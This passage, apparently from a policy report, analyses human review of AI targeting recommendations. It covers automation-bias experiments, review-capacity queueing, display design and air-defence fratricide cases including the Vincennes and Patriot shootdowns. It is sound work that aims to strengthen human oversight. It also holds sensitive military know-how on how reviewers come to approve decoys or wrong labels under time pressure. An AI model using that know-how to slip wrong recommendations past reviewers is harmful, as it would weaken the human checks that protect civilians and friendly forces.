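Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. To see who followed bad advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could confirm the answer from the picture.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
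|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two pairs of figures for wrong advice differ mainly in their denominators. The 9.0% is 143 cases out of 1,592 rounds, but the advice was right in about half of those rounds. The second pair uses only the rounds with wrong advice, 870 across both groups, and adjusts for sex, age, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. It is roughly twice the first pair, as expected. The second pair should be used for forecasts because it estimates how likely a reviewer is to follow wrong advice when given it.

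The cadets did better than the civilians on both measures, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets' rate is imprecise because it is based on only about 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

The figures for right advice are much less informative than they look. Kahn and colleagues class rejection of right advice as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But they count anyone who did not change their answer as having rejected the advice, even someone who had already identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed. The numbers make sense only if such people are included, because if about half of the 1,592 rounds carried right advice, the 718 cases of "aversion" among civilians are nine-tenths of them. Kahn and colleagues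 acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. It would be more useful to know how often people who had the aircraft wrong ignored right advice, but the published counts do not show this.

The cadets may have done better than the civilians when the advice was wrong partly because they were more skilled. The civilians scored 52% in the practice rounds, and guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so many of them were more or less guessing and had little reason to resist advice. The statistical adjustment includes the practice score, but five rounds measure skill crudely. Other possible reasons are that the cadets were volunteers from a compulsory course who earned a small bonus mark, and that they had professional reasons to care about identifying aircraft.

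Kahn and colleagues favour military education and experience with AI as the explanation, though they say they cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives this little support, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. The civilians had also answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because recognising an aircraft does not require knowledge of technology. That is fair for recognition, but people's willingness to believe a machine could well have changed in three years.

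The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5%) as when told it was still in training (4.6%), while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. The cadets used good judgement on the information they had, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so they were relying on a false claim. A supplier that overstates its test results could therefore mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

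A cadet answering a survey is also in a very different situation from a targeting officer in the tenth hour of a shift. The experiment did not test whether people notice what the machine fails to flag.

Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) offers some evidence about attitudes elsewhere in the US military. It used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary cases whose features vary at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, this experiment and an earlier study of cadets show people who trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of its proper use and oversight. Such caution is welcome, but attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour here, since the airline pilots also held the cautious view about fire warnings and still shut down the engine.

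### Forecasting what gets through

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 30 are wrong. If reviewers followed wrong advice at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3%, they would accept about 2.5 of the 30. At the civilians' rate of 18.2%, they would accept about 5.5. On these figures, choosing and training reviewers well would stop about three more bad recommendations in every thousand, which could matter a great deal if they are strikes.

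The forecast is too optimistic, partly because the experiment counted people as following the AI only if they changed their answer to match it. It left out people who had already misidentified the aircraft before the AI made the same mistake. In a headquarters, those wrong recommendations would also be approved. If reviewers working alone are right 77% of the time, as the cadets were in practice, about 7 of the 30 wrong recommendations will reach someone who already agrees with them. The total approved is then between nine and ten, not 2.5. For reviewers who are right 52% of the time, it is about 20.

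The rates also come from cadets who received advice that was wrong about half the time. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate aids, reviewers who have worked for months with a tool that errs in 3% of cases will probably check its advice less carefully than the cadets did.

The forecast fails when the reviewer sees only the machine's own data. In the easy rounds, people had a picture of the aircraft and a guide to its features, so they could find the error if they looked. Now suppose that 20 of the 30 wrong recommendations come from false inputs, such as decoys or out-of-date positions, that look sound on the officer's screen. The other 10 are mistakes that the officer can see. Using the simple rates again, reviewers as good as the cadets accept all 20 of the first kind and about one of the second, while reviewers like the civilians accept all 20 and about two, for totals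 of about 21 and 22. The better reviewers' advantage nearly disappears because even a diligent reviewer can't catch a false input without independent information to check it against. For these 20 cases, an extra report from a patrol would help more than any amount of training.

### When it is right to give way

For a simple yes-or-no question one can work out how much reliance a machine's accuracy warrants. Let the machine be right with probability a and the officer with probability h, and suppose their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the machine is the one in the right are

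a(1 − h) : (1 − a)h

If the machine is right 97% of the time and the officer 80%, the odds that the machine is the one that's right when they disagree are 0.194 to 0.024, or about eight to one. An officer who overruled it at every disagreement would usually make things worse. If the machine were right only half the time, like the advice in the aircraft experiment, the odds would be four to one in the officer's favour.

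A reviewer who gives way to the software in most disagreements may be acting reasonably, so a low rate of refusals does not by itself prove automation bias. Whether the odds are good enough to act on depends on the decision. Odds of eight to one in the software's favour are good enough for rerouting a supply convoy. For a strike, they leave roughly a one in nine chance that the officer is right and the vehicles are lorries, which is a strong reason to look again before choosing between the two answers.

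People often accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five experiments in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system that was more than 90% accurate. The system improved their accuracy considerably, but they never did as well as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that most people find easy, and they overruled many of its correct decisions.

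Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a military example of rejecting good information. Romeo and Conti (2025) offer some reasons for this kind of error in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies. Trust can fall sharply after a machine's first failure. People who are sure of their own judgement but understand little about the AI tend to rely on it when it confirms what they think and dismiss it when it does not. This habit is particularly harmful because they dismiss the advice when it could correct a mistake.

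As with the review of machine-made plans, even mild aversion leads people to reject many sound recommendations when most advice is good. Reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of the 970 sound recommendations lose about 49. These losses are an argument for letting the machine decide alone. Carragher and Hancock's results support that for matching faces, where the system was better and the two kinds of mistake may be about equally serious. The argument is also stronger for logistics, where a rejected route just means the fuel arrives late, than for strikes.

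### What reduces the errors

The most direct evidence on training comes from Skitka's second experiment, in which students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of them. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with ordinary training but still more than four in ten. This training did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

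Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect either, and adding a second person didn't help. The second student shared responsibility for watching the display, but looked at the same screen and also had sums to do. This result is a reason to doubt that requiring two signatures makes an approval twice as safe. A second reviewer with separate information might be more useful, but this experiment did not test that.

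Telling people they are responsible appears to have little effect. *Check the box!* reports an experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI system. People who had learned that the system made errors spent an average of 74 seconds examining one set of detailed data, compared with 55 for people reminded of their responsibility and 48 for the control group. The groups had only about 30 members each, and the times varied widely. Mosier and colleagues likewise found that imposing accountability on pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

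This is encouraging for training on known failures, and a headquarters could give more specific warnings than any of these experiments did. It could tell analysts that the software confuses covered lorries with launchers, which gives them something to look for, instead of only warning them that the software can be wrong. But nobody has shown that such training also prevents algorithm aversion. Skitka's experiment measured only over-reliance, so the students who obeyed fewer wrong instructions may also have begun to ignore good ones.

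Another common proposal is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This prevents them from simply adopting its answer, but they may still abandon their own. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation, then had a robot disagree with them at random. People reversed their identifications even though the robot's objections carried no information. The aircraft experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much worse that would be. A more certain benefit of recording a first answer is that the record shows afterwards how often officers changed their minds and whether they were right to.

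Well-calibrated confidence figures should in principle reduce both errors by helping people judge when to accept advice and when to reject it. Figures are well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of the labels that the software marks as 90% certain turn out to be right. In Skitka's engine scenarios, people who saw the reliability of both sources used that information sensibly. The benefit is less clear in live tasks. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* found that people performed about as well with a plain yes-or-no aid as with one that gave graded judgements, and fell well short of the ideal with both. Confidence figures can also become poorly calibrated without anyone noticing. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a usually reliable system may keep making confident errors when it meets an unfamiliar kind of case.

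Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining how the software reached its answer often makes a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that very technical or very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust. They see more promise in designs that get people to verify the answer themselves. However, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that the remedies tested up to then, including those aimed at verification, had little success.

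A record of how the software has performed on each type of case would probably help officers more than an average error rate. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 recommendations concern vehicles in the open and 5 of these are wrong, while 100 concern vehicles under covers and 25 of these are wrong. An officer who knows only the average error rate of 3% may relax about every recommendation. With the separate rates of 0.6% and 25%, the officer has reason to accept most of the first group and question all of the second, which is a tenth of the recommendations but contains 25 of the 30 errors. The record would need constant updating, because an enemy who worked out which cases officers were accepting without question would start putting decoys in the open.

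## Giving reviewers enough time and information to judge

An officer can question one in ten of the software's recommendations only if the staff has enough time. Commanders can estimate this before they buy the software by comparing the hours of review it would require with the hours the staff has available.

### Calculating review capacity

Let recommendations arrive at a rate of λ an hour, and let each of c review teams complete μ reviews an hour. The load on the staff is

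load = λ/(cμ)

Below 1, the teams keep up on average. Above 1, either a backlog grows or the reviews get shorter.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The reviews take 500 team-hours, so at least 21 teams must work without pause, or 42 if they work 12-hour shifts. With ten teams working around the clock, the load is about 2.1 times their capacity, and they can avoid a backlog only by cutting each review to 14.4 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, but US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Analysts prepare many real targets long before a war, so the staff may only have to confirm that nothing has changed.

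Shorter reviews leave out whole steps. If a team spends 5 minutes reading the file, 10 comparing images and 15 getting a report from a separate source, a limit of 14.4 minutes leaves no time to get the report. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 30 errors, 20 of the errors came from false inputs that looked sound on the screen. The ten teams would have skipped the only step that could catch those 20, and the log would still show that a person had approved each one.

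A load just below 1 is also risky, because recommendations arrive unevenly. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and widely varying review times, gives these average waits before a review starts:

| Teams | Load | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.99 | Nearly 3 hours |
| 22 | 0.95 | 19 minutes |
| 23 | 0.91 | 8 minutes |
| 25 | 0.83 | 2 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and with 21 teams the queue would take weeks to reach its full length. The teams in the last row are idle a sixth of the time. That slack lets them handle the next rush, though a commander short of people may see it as waste.

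A commander whose staff is overloaded can add teams, accept delay, or limit how many recommendations the software issues. If the commander does none of these, reviewers will probably spend less time on each recommendation, because they can do that without asking anyone.

Timing one review in a quiet room also overstates μ. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found a similar problem in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a simulation study of how many drones one operator can handle. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, simple division gives ten drones per operator, but this leaves out the time drones wait while the operator deals with others, works out what is going on, or fails to notice that they need help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of situation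 awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones acted on their own unless the operator objected, lost awareness reduced capacity by 36%.

Supervising drones differs from reviewing targets, so the exact percentages may not apply to review teams. But if those teams also lost 36% of their speed, the 1,000 recommendations would need 33 teams instead of 21. A force should therefore measure μ in a working headquarters, with interruptions and late in a shift.

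### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The most quoted evidence that a small staff can cope comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the US 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. They began with basic simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Based on interviews and a visit to one exercise, Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that roughly 20 people matched the 2003 Iraq targeting cell, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. That cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

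That wording leaves open how many of the two thousand worked on targeting itself. In a later summary, CSET, the centre that published the study, said more bluntly that a 20-person team did what "had required a team of 2,000". Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, so outsiders cannot compare how often the two cells chose a wrong target. The corps itself had mixed feelings about the software, and its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

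Much of the saving came from eliminating tedious work. The software gave artillery staff direct access to satellite images, highlighted those worth examining, and passed each request from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit and back to the analyst who assessed the damage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in remarks quoted by CSIS that people had previously used eight or nine systems and "were literally moving detections left and right". People who copy coordinates by hand make mistakes, but they also read what they copy and may notice that a position is in the middle of a lake or that a photograph is two years old.

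Drew Cukor recalled that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that split held for the staff of 2003, their analysis amounted to the full-time work of 60 people, three times what 20 people could do even if software did all the gathering. This suggests that the small cell may have left some of the judging to the software, as well as the gathering. The evidence is weak, because Cukor's figures were an offhand estimate and the exercise may have needed less analysis than the war.

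Anyone who wants to copy the result should list the checks that the larger staff made and find out who makes each one now. Someone on that staff may have noticed that two reports came from the same radar, checked whether a building was on the list of protected sites, or estimated how many people lived next door. Software can check the list faster and more reliably than a tired captain, provided someone keeps it up to date.

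Some checks may have lost staff for reasons unrelated to software. At a hearing in May, covered in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), lawmakers accused the Pentagon of gutting its effort to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon's Inspector General had found that the department had started to shut the programme down although the law required it to continue. The programme's procedures were meant to help commanders understand where civilians are and what puts them at risk, which a targeting officer with a few minutes per case can't work out alone.

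The corps' experience shows why it matters to keep people who can tell whether an answer is right. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers working alongside them improved it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that Maven correctly identified 60% of tanks in early tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and only 30% in snow. The software has improved a great deal since, but a later version may also perform badly in some conditions, and somebody has to be able to recognise when it does.

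The Army hopes to go well beyond the exercise result. Probasco reports that its leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting targets they dismiss as well as those they choose. If a cell of 20 made them all, each decision would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's time. This average is less alarming if most decisions are easy. If 900 were dismissals that took two seconds each, the other 100 would get nearly 12 minutes each, which is enough to study an image but probably not to send a drone for a second look.

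### The September hearing

Lawmakers have begun to ask about review time as well as who authorises an attack. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI reduces the time available to intervene. Their concern went beyond weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

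The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None spoke for a headquarters that uses the software, so the hearing is better evidence of how widely people share the worry than of how long reviews take.

Several bills before Congress would require human judgement over the use of force, but Just Security finds that they do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. A law could hardly set one review time for every case, because targets as different as a fuel convoy and an apartment block need very different reviews. It could more easily require commanders to record how many recommendations they receive, how many reviewers are on duty and how long each case takes to review. An inspector could then see when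 a headquarters had approved more recommendations than its staff could have checked.

### What has to be on the screen

A reviewer who sees only a label and a score can do little with extra time. In the strike on the four vehicles at the river crossing, the officer first needs to know where the label "rocket launcher" came from and how old the data are. A vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 20 kilometres away after half an hour, and a barracks may have become a clinic since it was last photographed.

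Software can make one observation look like several. Suppose launchers and lorries are equally common near the crossing, and each of two reports is nine times as likely if the vehicles are launchers as if they are lorries. If the reports are independent, the odds in favour of launchers are 81 to 1. If both come from the same drone video, the odds are only 9 to 1, which leaves a one in ten chance that the vehicles are lorries. An officer who sees two green ticks can't tell which is the case, so the screen should show which sensor each report came from.

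The officer also needs a confidence figure for this type of case instead of an overall average. If the software has few past cases like this one, it should show that instead of a precise percentage.

The officer should be able to see which alternatives the software rejected, why it ranked them lower, and by how much. These include other readings of the evidence, such as timber lorries, and other actions, such as waiting or sending a patrol. The officer needs this information because a plan that beat the next one by a single point deserves a different review from one that was the only option within reach.

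Reviewers can also judge advice better when the software shows what would change it. In the escort problem, the software sent the aircraft to the convoy unless the flight's weight was more than twice the convoy's. If the screen displayed this threshold, the officer would know to ask whether the flight mattered that much more, and an officer who knew about the envoy on board could answer. For the vehicles, the software might show that the recommendation depends on one radio intercept from the same morning. The officer could then use the available minutes to examine that intercept.

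Finally, refusing must be as easy for the officer as approving. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a form, a written reason and a call to a superior, the design favours approval, regardless of the manual's rules on human control. At 14.4 minutes a case, ten minutes of paperwork for one refusal takes up most of the time for the next review. Developers need reasons for refusals to correct the software, but someone else can collect them after the shift. They could also ask for reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that officers have no incentive to approve just to avoid questions.

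### Explanations and forced checks

Many suppliers respond to these demands with explanations, such as highlighted parts of an image or a paragraph of reasons. Individual experiments show why Romeo and Conti doubted that such explanations improve decisions.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept those answers, whether right or wrong.

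Showing how the software works can make its mistakes harder to spot. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model used each feature, while others saw only its estimate. Seeing the workings of a simple model helped people predict its estimates, but people who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. A targeting screen that displays every factor behind a score could have the same effect, which is a reason to show the few facts the advice depends on.

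Explanations help when they make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and a simulated AI that suggested the exit. People decided whether to engage with an explanation partly by weighing the effort against what they stood to gain. When a maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check, they followed fewer wrong suggestions. For the crossing, a useful explanation is a link to the four seconds of video that show a launch rail. A fluent paragraph about why the vehicles resemble launchers takes longer to read and gives the officer nothing to check it against.

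All of these experiments used members of the public on tasks without danger, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for officers. The results still shift the burden of proof to any supplier who says that explanations make review safer. The supplier should show that reviewers reject more wrong advice when given explanations, which surveys of officers' trust in the product can't do.

Other designs make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with ordinary explanations. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. Across 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs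 that worked best, so a force that chooses software by asking users what they like may choose the version that does least to stop them relying on wrong advice.

Forced thinking also uses up review capacity. If recording a first judgement adds six minutes to a 30-minute review, the load on 25 teams rises from 0.83 to 1, and the queue starts to grow without limit. Staff would soon rush the step meant to slow them down. A headquarters using this design would have to add reviewers or reserve it for the decisions that need it most.

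An independent check goes further, because a reviewer's first judgement from the same video may repeat the software's mistake. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is probably the most useful requirement Congress has considered for dealing with false inputs, though "non-AI" is not quite the right test. A second sensor may add a good deal even if it has its own recognition software, but a human report that repeats what the first software displayed adds nothing. The test should be whether the two sources could both be wrong for the same reason.

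In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) argued that time pressure can make people even less likely to look for evidence against a computer's answer. Cummings advised against high degrees of automation where decisions are urgent and the constraints keep changing, as in military command, because no decision aid is perfectly reliable in those conditions. The machine should take over repetitive work and leave people an active part in the decision.

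A staff with ten minutes can judge, and whether it does depends largely on the quality of the display. The usual view that urgency is the best reason to automate therefore doesn't apply in that case. It still holds for a ship under missile attack, where no screen design will give the crew time to judge.

### When delay costs lives

Supporters of faster targeting object that a slow check can kill people too. This is true, and one can estimate when it matters. Let q be the share of labels that are wrong, r the share of those errors that a check catches, and N the number of people a mistaken strike kills. Let p be the chance that real launchers fire during the check, and M the number they would then kill. The check saves more lives than it costs if

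q·r·N > (1 − q)·p·M

If one label in ten is wrong, the check catches 70% of the errors, a mistaken strike kills four drivers and a salvo kills six soldiers, then the check saves lives on balance only when p is below about 5%. For launchers that are preparing to fire, p could easily exceed that in ten minutes, in which case a ten-minute check would, on these invented numbers, cause more deaths than it prevented. The formula also leaves out real launchers that the check wrongly clears, which would add to the deaths it causes.

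But this doesn't mean the officer should skip the check. With a second sensor already over the crossing, the check takes one minute, and it would do more harm than good only if the launchers had more than a 5% chance of firing in that minute. The formula also doesn't settle the legal question, because the law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target and does not let them trade drivers' lives for soldiers' lives one for one.

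ARI (2026) is a US advocacy group that wants Congress to write human control of lethal decisions into law. In a separate article, it grants that even a five-second minimum before an autonomous system acts could be a disadvantage against an enemy without one. It replies that US systems already work with delays from slow links and limited computing power, and account for them in how they engage. That is a fair reply for a five-second delay, but five seconds only gives a person time to stop something obviously wrong, and a review that compares sources takes minutes.

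Much of command can spare those minutes. Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. If "weeks" means two weeks and "hours" means five, adding a half-hour review gives up less than 0.2% of the time saved. CSET likewise suggests that software could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which air staffs plan each day's sorties. A planner who saves a day can spend an hour of it on checking. In such cases headquarters are short of reviewers rather than time, and they can address this by moving some of the people freed by the software into review.

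Commanders can also have much of the checking done before a war starts, when analysts can verify fixed sites, estimate harm to people nearby and take legal advice. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 recommendations concern such sites and need only a five-minute check that nothing has changed, while the other 300 need the full half hour. The total falls from 500 team-hours to about 208, so nine teams are enough instead of 21. Ten teams, which could give each case only 14.4 minutes before, can now give every review the time it needs. The saving depends on analysts updating the files honestly, because a file that was correct three years ago is dangerous if everyone assumes it is still accurate.

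Some checks can run in parallel. If an image analyst, a lawyer and a weapons planner each need ten minutes, they can finish in ten minutes by working at the same time, instead of thirty by working in turn. Working at the same time also keeps them from adopting one another's conclusions. The work still takes thirty person-minutes, so parallel checks shorten the delay for one urgent case without increasing the number of cases a staff can handle in a day. A headquarters that mistakes faster answers for greater capacity will run short of reviewers when the pace rises.

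Reviewers should spend the most time on actions that cannot be undone. A strike on a building needs the full half hour unless waiting clearly puts people in danger, while rerouting a supply truck needs little or no review.

Just Security describes a Senate bill that would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to additional human review. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it depends on the software measuring its own uncertainty accurately. The software would label a good decoy with high confidence, so the filter would miss it. Reviewers should therefore also examine a random sample of confident recommendations, and every recommendation for an irreversible action, whatever its confidence score.

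## Keeping people able to take over: lessons from air defence

A reviewer can question a confident recommendation only if they still know how to do the work. Air defence crews have faced this problem longer than anyone else in command, because their software has been able to fire by itself for more than forty years. Official inquiries have also reconstructed several of the crews' worst mistakes almost second by second.

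### Who fires

Aegis is the US Navy's system of radars, computers and missiles for defending ships. Patriot is the US Army's main system for defending troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Both let the crew choose how much to automate. In broad terms, an Aegis crew can approve each engagement, or set criteria in advance and let the system fire at whatever meets them. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve each action, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto.

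*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks this approach suited Safeguard but not Patriot, which operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and airliners. Automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

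When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode more than it should have. Hawley warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper, without effect.

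### A climbing airliner reported as descending

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's accounts with the ship's recordings, which show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code.

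The first mistake involved a friend-or-foe query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. An operator selected the airliner's track but left the query pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. The reply, probably from a military aircraft on the ground there, carried a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the identification.

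Less than a minute before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although the petty officer's own display showed it climbing. The captain's principal adviser on air threats had the same figures on a console but passed the report on without checking them. The adviser later said of the colleagues who had made the report, "I had no reason to doubt them". The captain was busy with the gunboats and was watching a large screen that could not show altitude. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat.

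Navy medical specialists suggested that "scenario fulfillment" had played a part, in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

Senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the mistaken altitude report mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this report alone had settled the issue, since the aircraft was close enough to attack whether it was climbing or descending and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crist's view is more convincing, because the inquiry calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent and concludes that a captain who had relied only on the system's data might not have fired. According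 to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had also repeated the mistake in public, saying in his first account that the airliner was diving.

One crew member misread or misreported a number, and the others believed the spoken report. Nobody appears to have weighed it against the display before accepting it, so the common description of a crew overruling a machine that was right is only roughly true. The inquiry found that Aegis had worked as designed, but the captain had to look at a second screen for the altitude in the middle of a gunfight. The inquiry recommended adding altitude to the large screen.

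### Friendly aircraft reported as missiles

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures that had to coincide:

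- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of friend-or-foe query.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

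The British board of inquiry thought the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the service had handled human factors, puts it at less than ten seconds. Either way, the best response was to wait, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense".

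After this loss, commanders wanted a human check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died.

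The Defense Science Board (2005) pointed out that Patriot's settings were badly suited to the war. Crews were using a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down an aircraft on two of those sorties, or about one in 20,000. But US batteries made only 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. The error rate can therefore be very low per sortie and still be high per engagement. In a war with no missile attacks, every engagement would be a mistake, however rarely the software made one.

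### A fault the crew did not know about

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for Houthi missiles as the jets returned to their carrier in the Red Sea. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The downed jet's crew ejected and survived.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's friend-or-foe system had frequent faults, but that the people on watch did not know it had failed that night. Investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) blamed an "expectation and false belief" that this system and the data link with the aircraft were working. They also found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

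Suppose, for illustration, that 20 friendly aircraft approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that missiles never answer a query. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to answer, there are 0.2 silent aircraft for each missile, so five out of six silent tracks are missiles. If the equipment is faulty and half the friendly aircraft seem silent, there are ten silent aircraft for each missile, so only one silent track in 11 is a missile. A crew that does not know about the fault can therefore reason correctly and still shoot down friendly aircraft.

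The problem also affects non-American crews. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, 2026).

### Why neither simple rule works

| Aircraft | What the equipment showed | What people did | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | A steady climb, correctly | Believed a colleague who reported a descent | A look at the console |
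| Tornado | An aircraft labelled as a missile | Followed the label, as the Army had trained them to | Waiting, or contact with other units |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A missile that did not exist | Made the launchers ready without expecting them to fire | Remembering that the batteries were in automatic mode |
| F/A-18, 2024 | No identification of a friendly aircraft | Assumed that the equipment was working | Reporting the fault to the people on watch |

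A rule to trust the machine might have saved the airliner, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was more or less following that rule. Requiring a human to be in charge would have changed little, because a person took part in every one of these decisions; the captain of the Vincennes, for example, turned a firing key.

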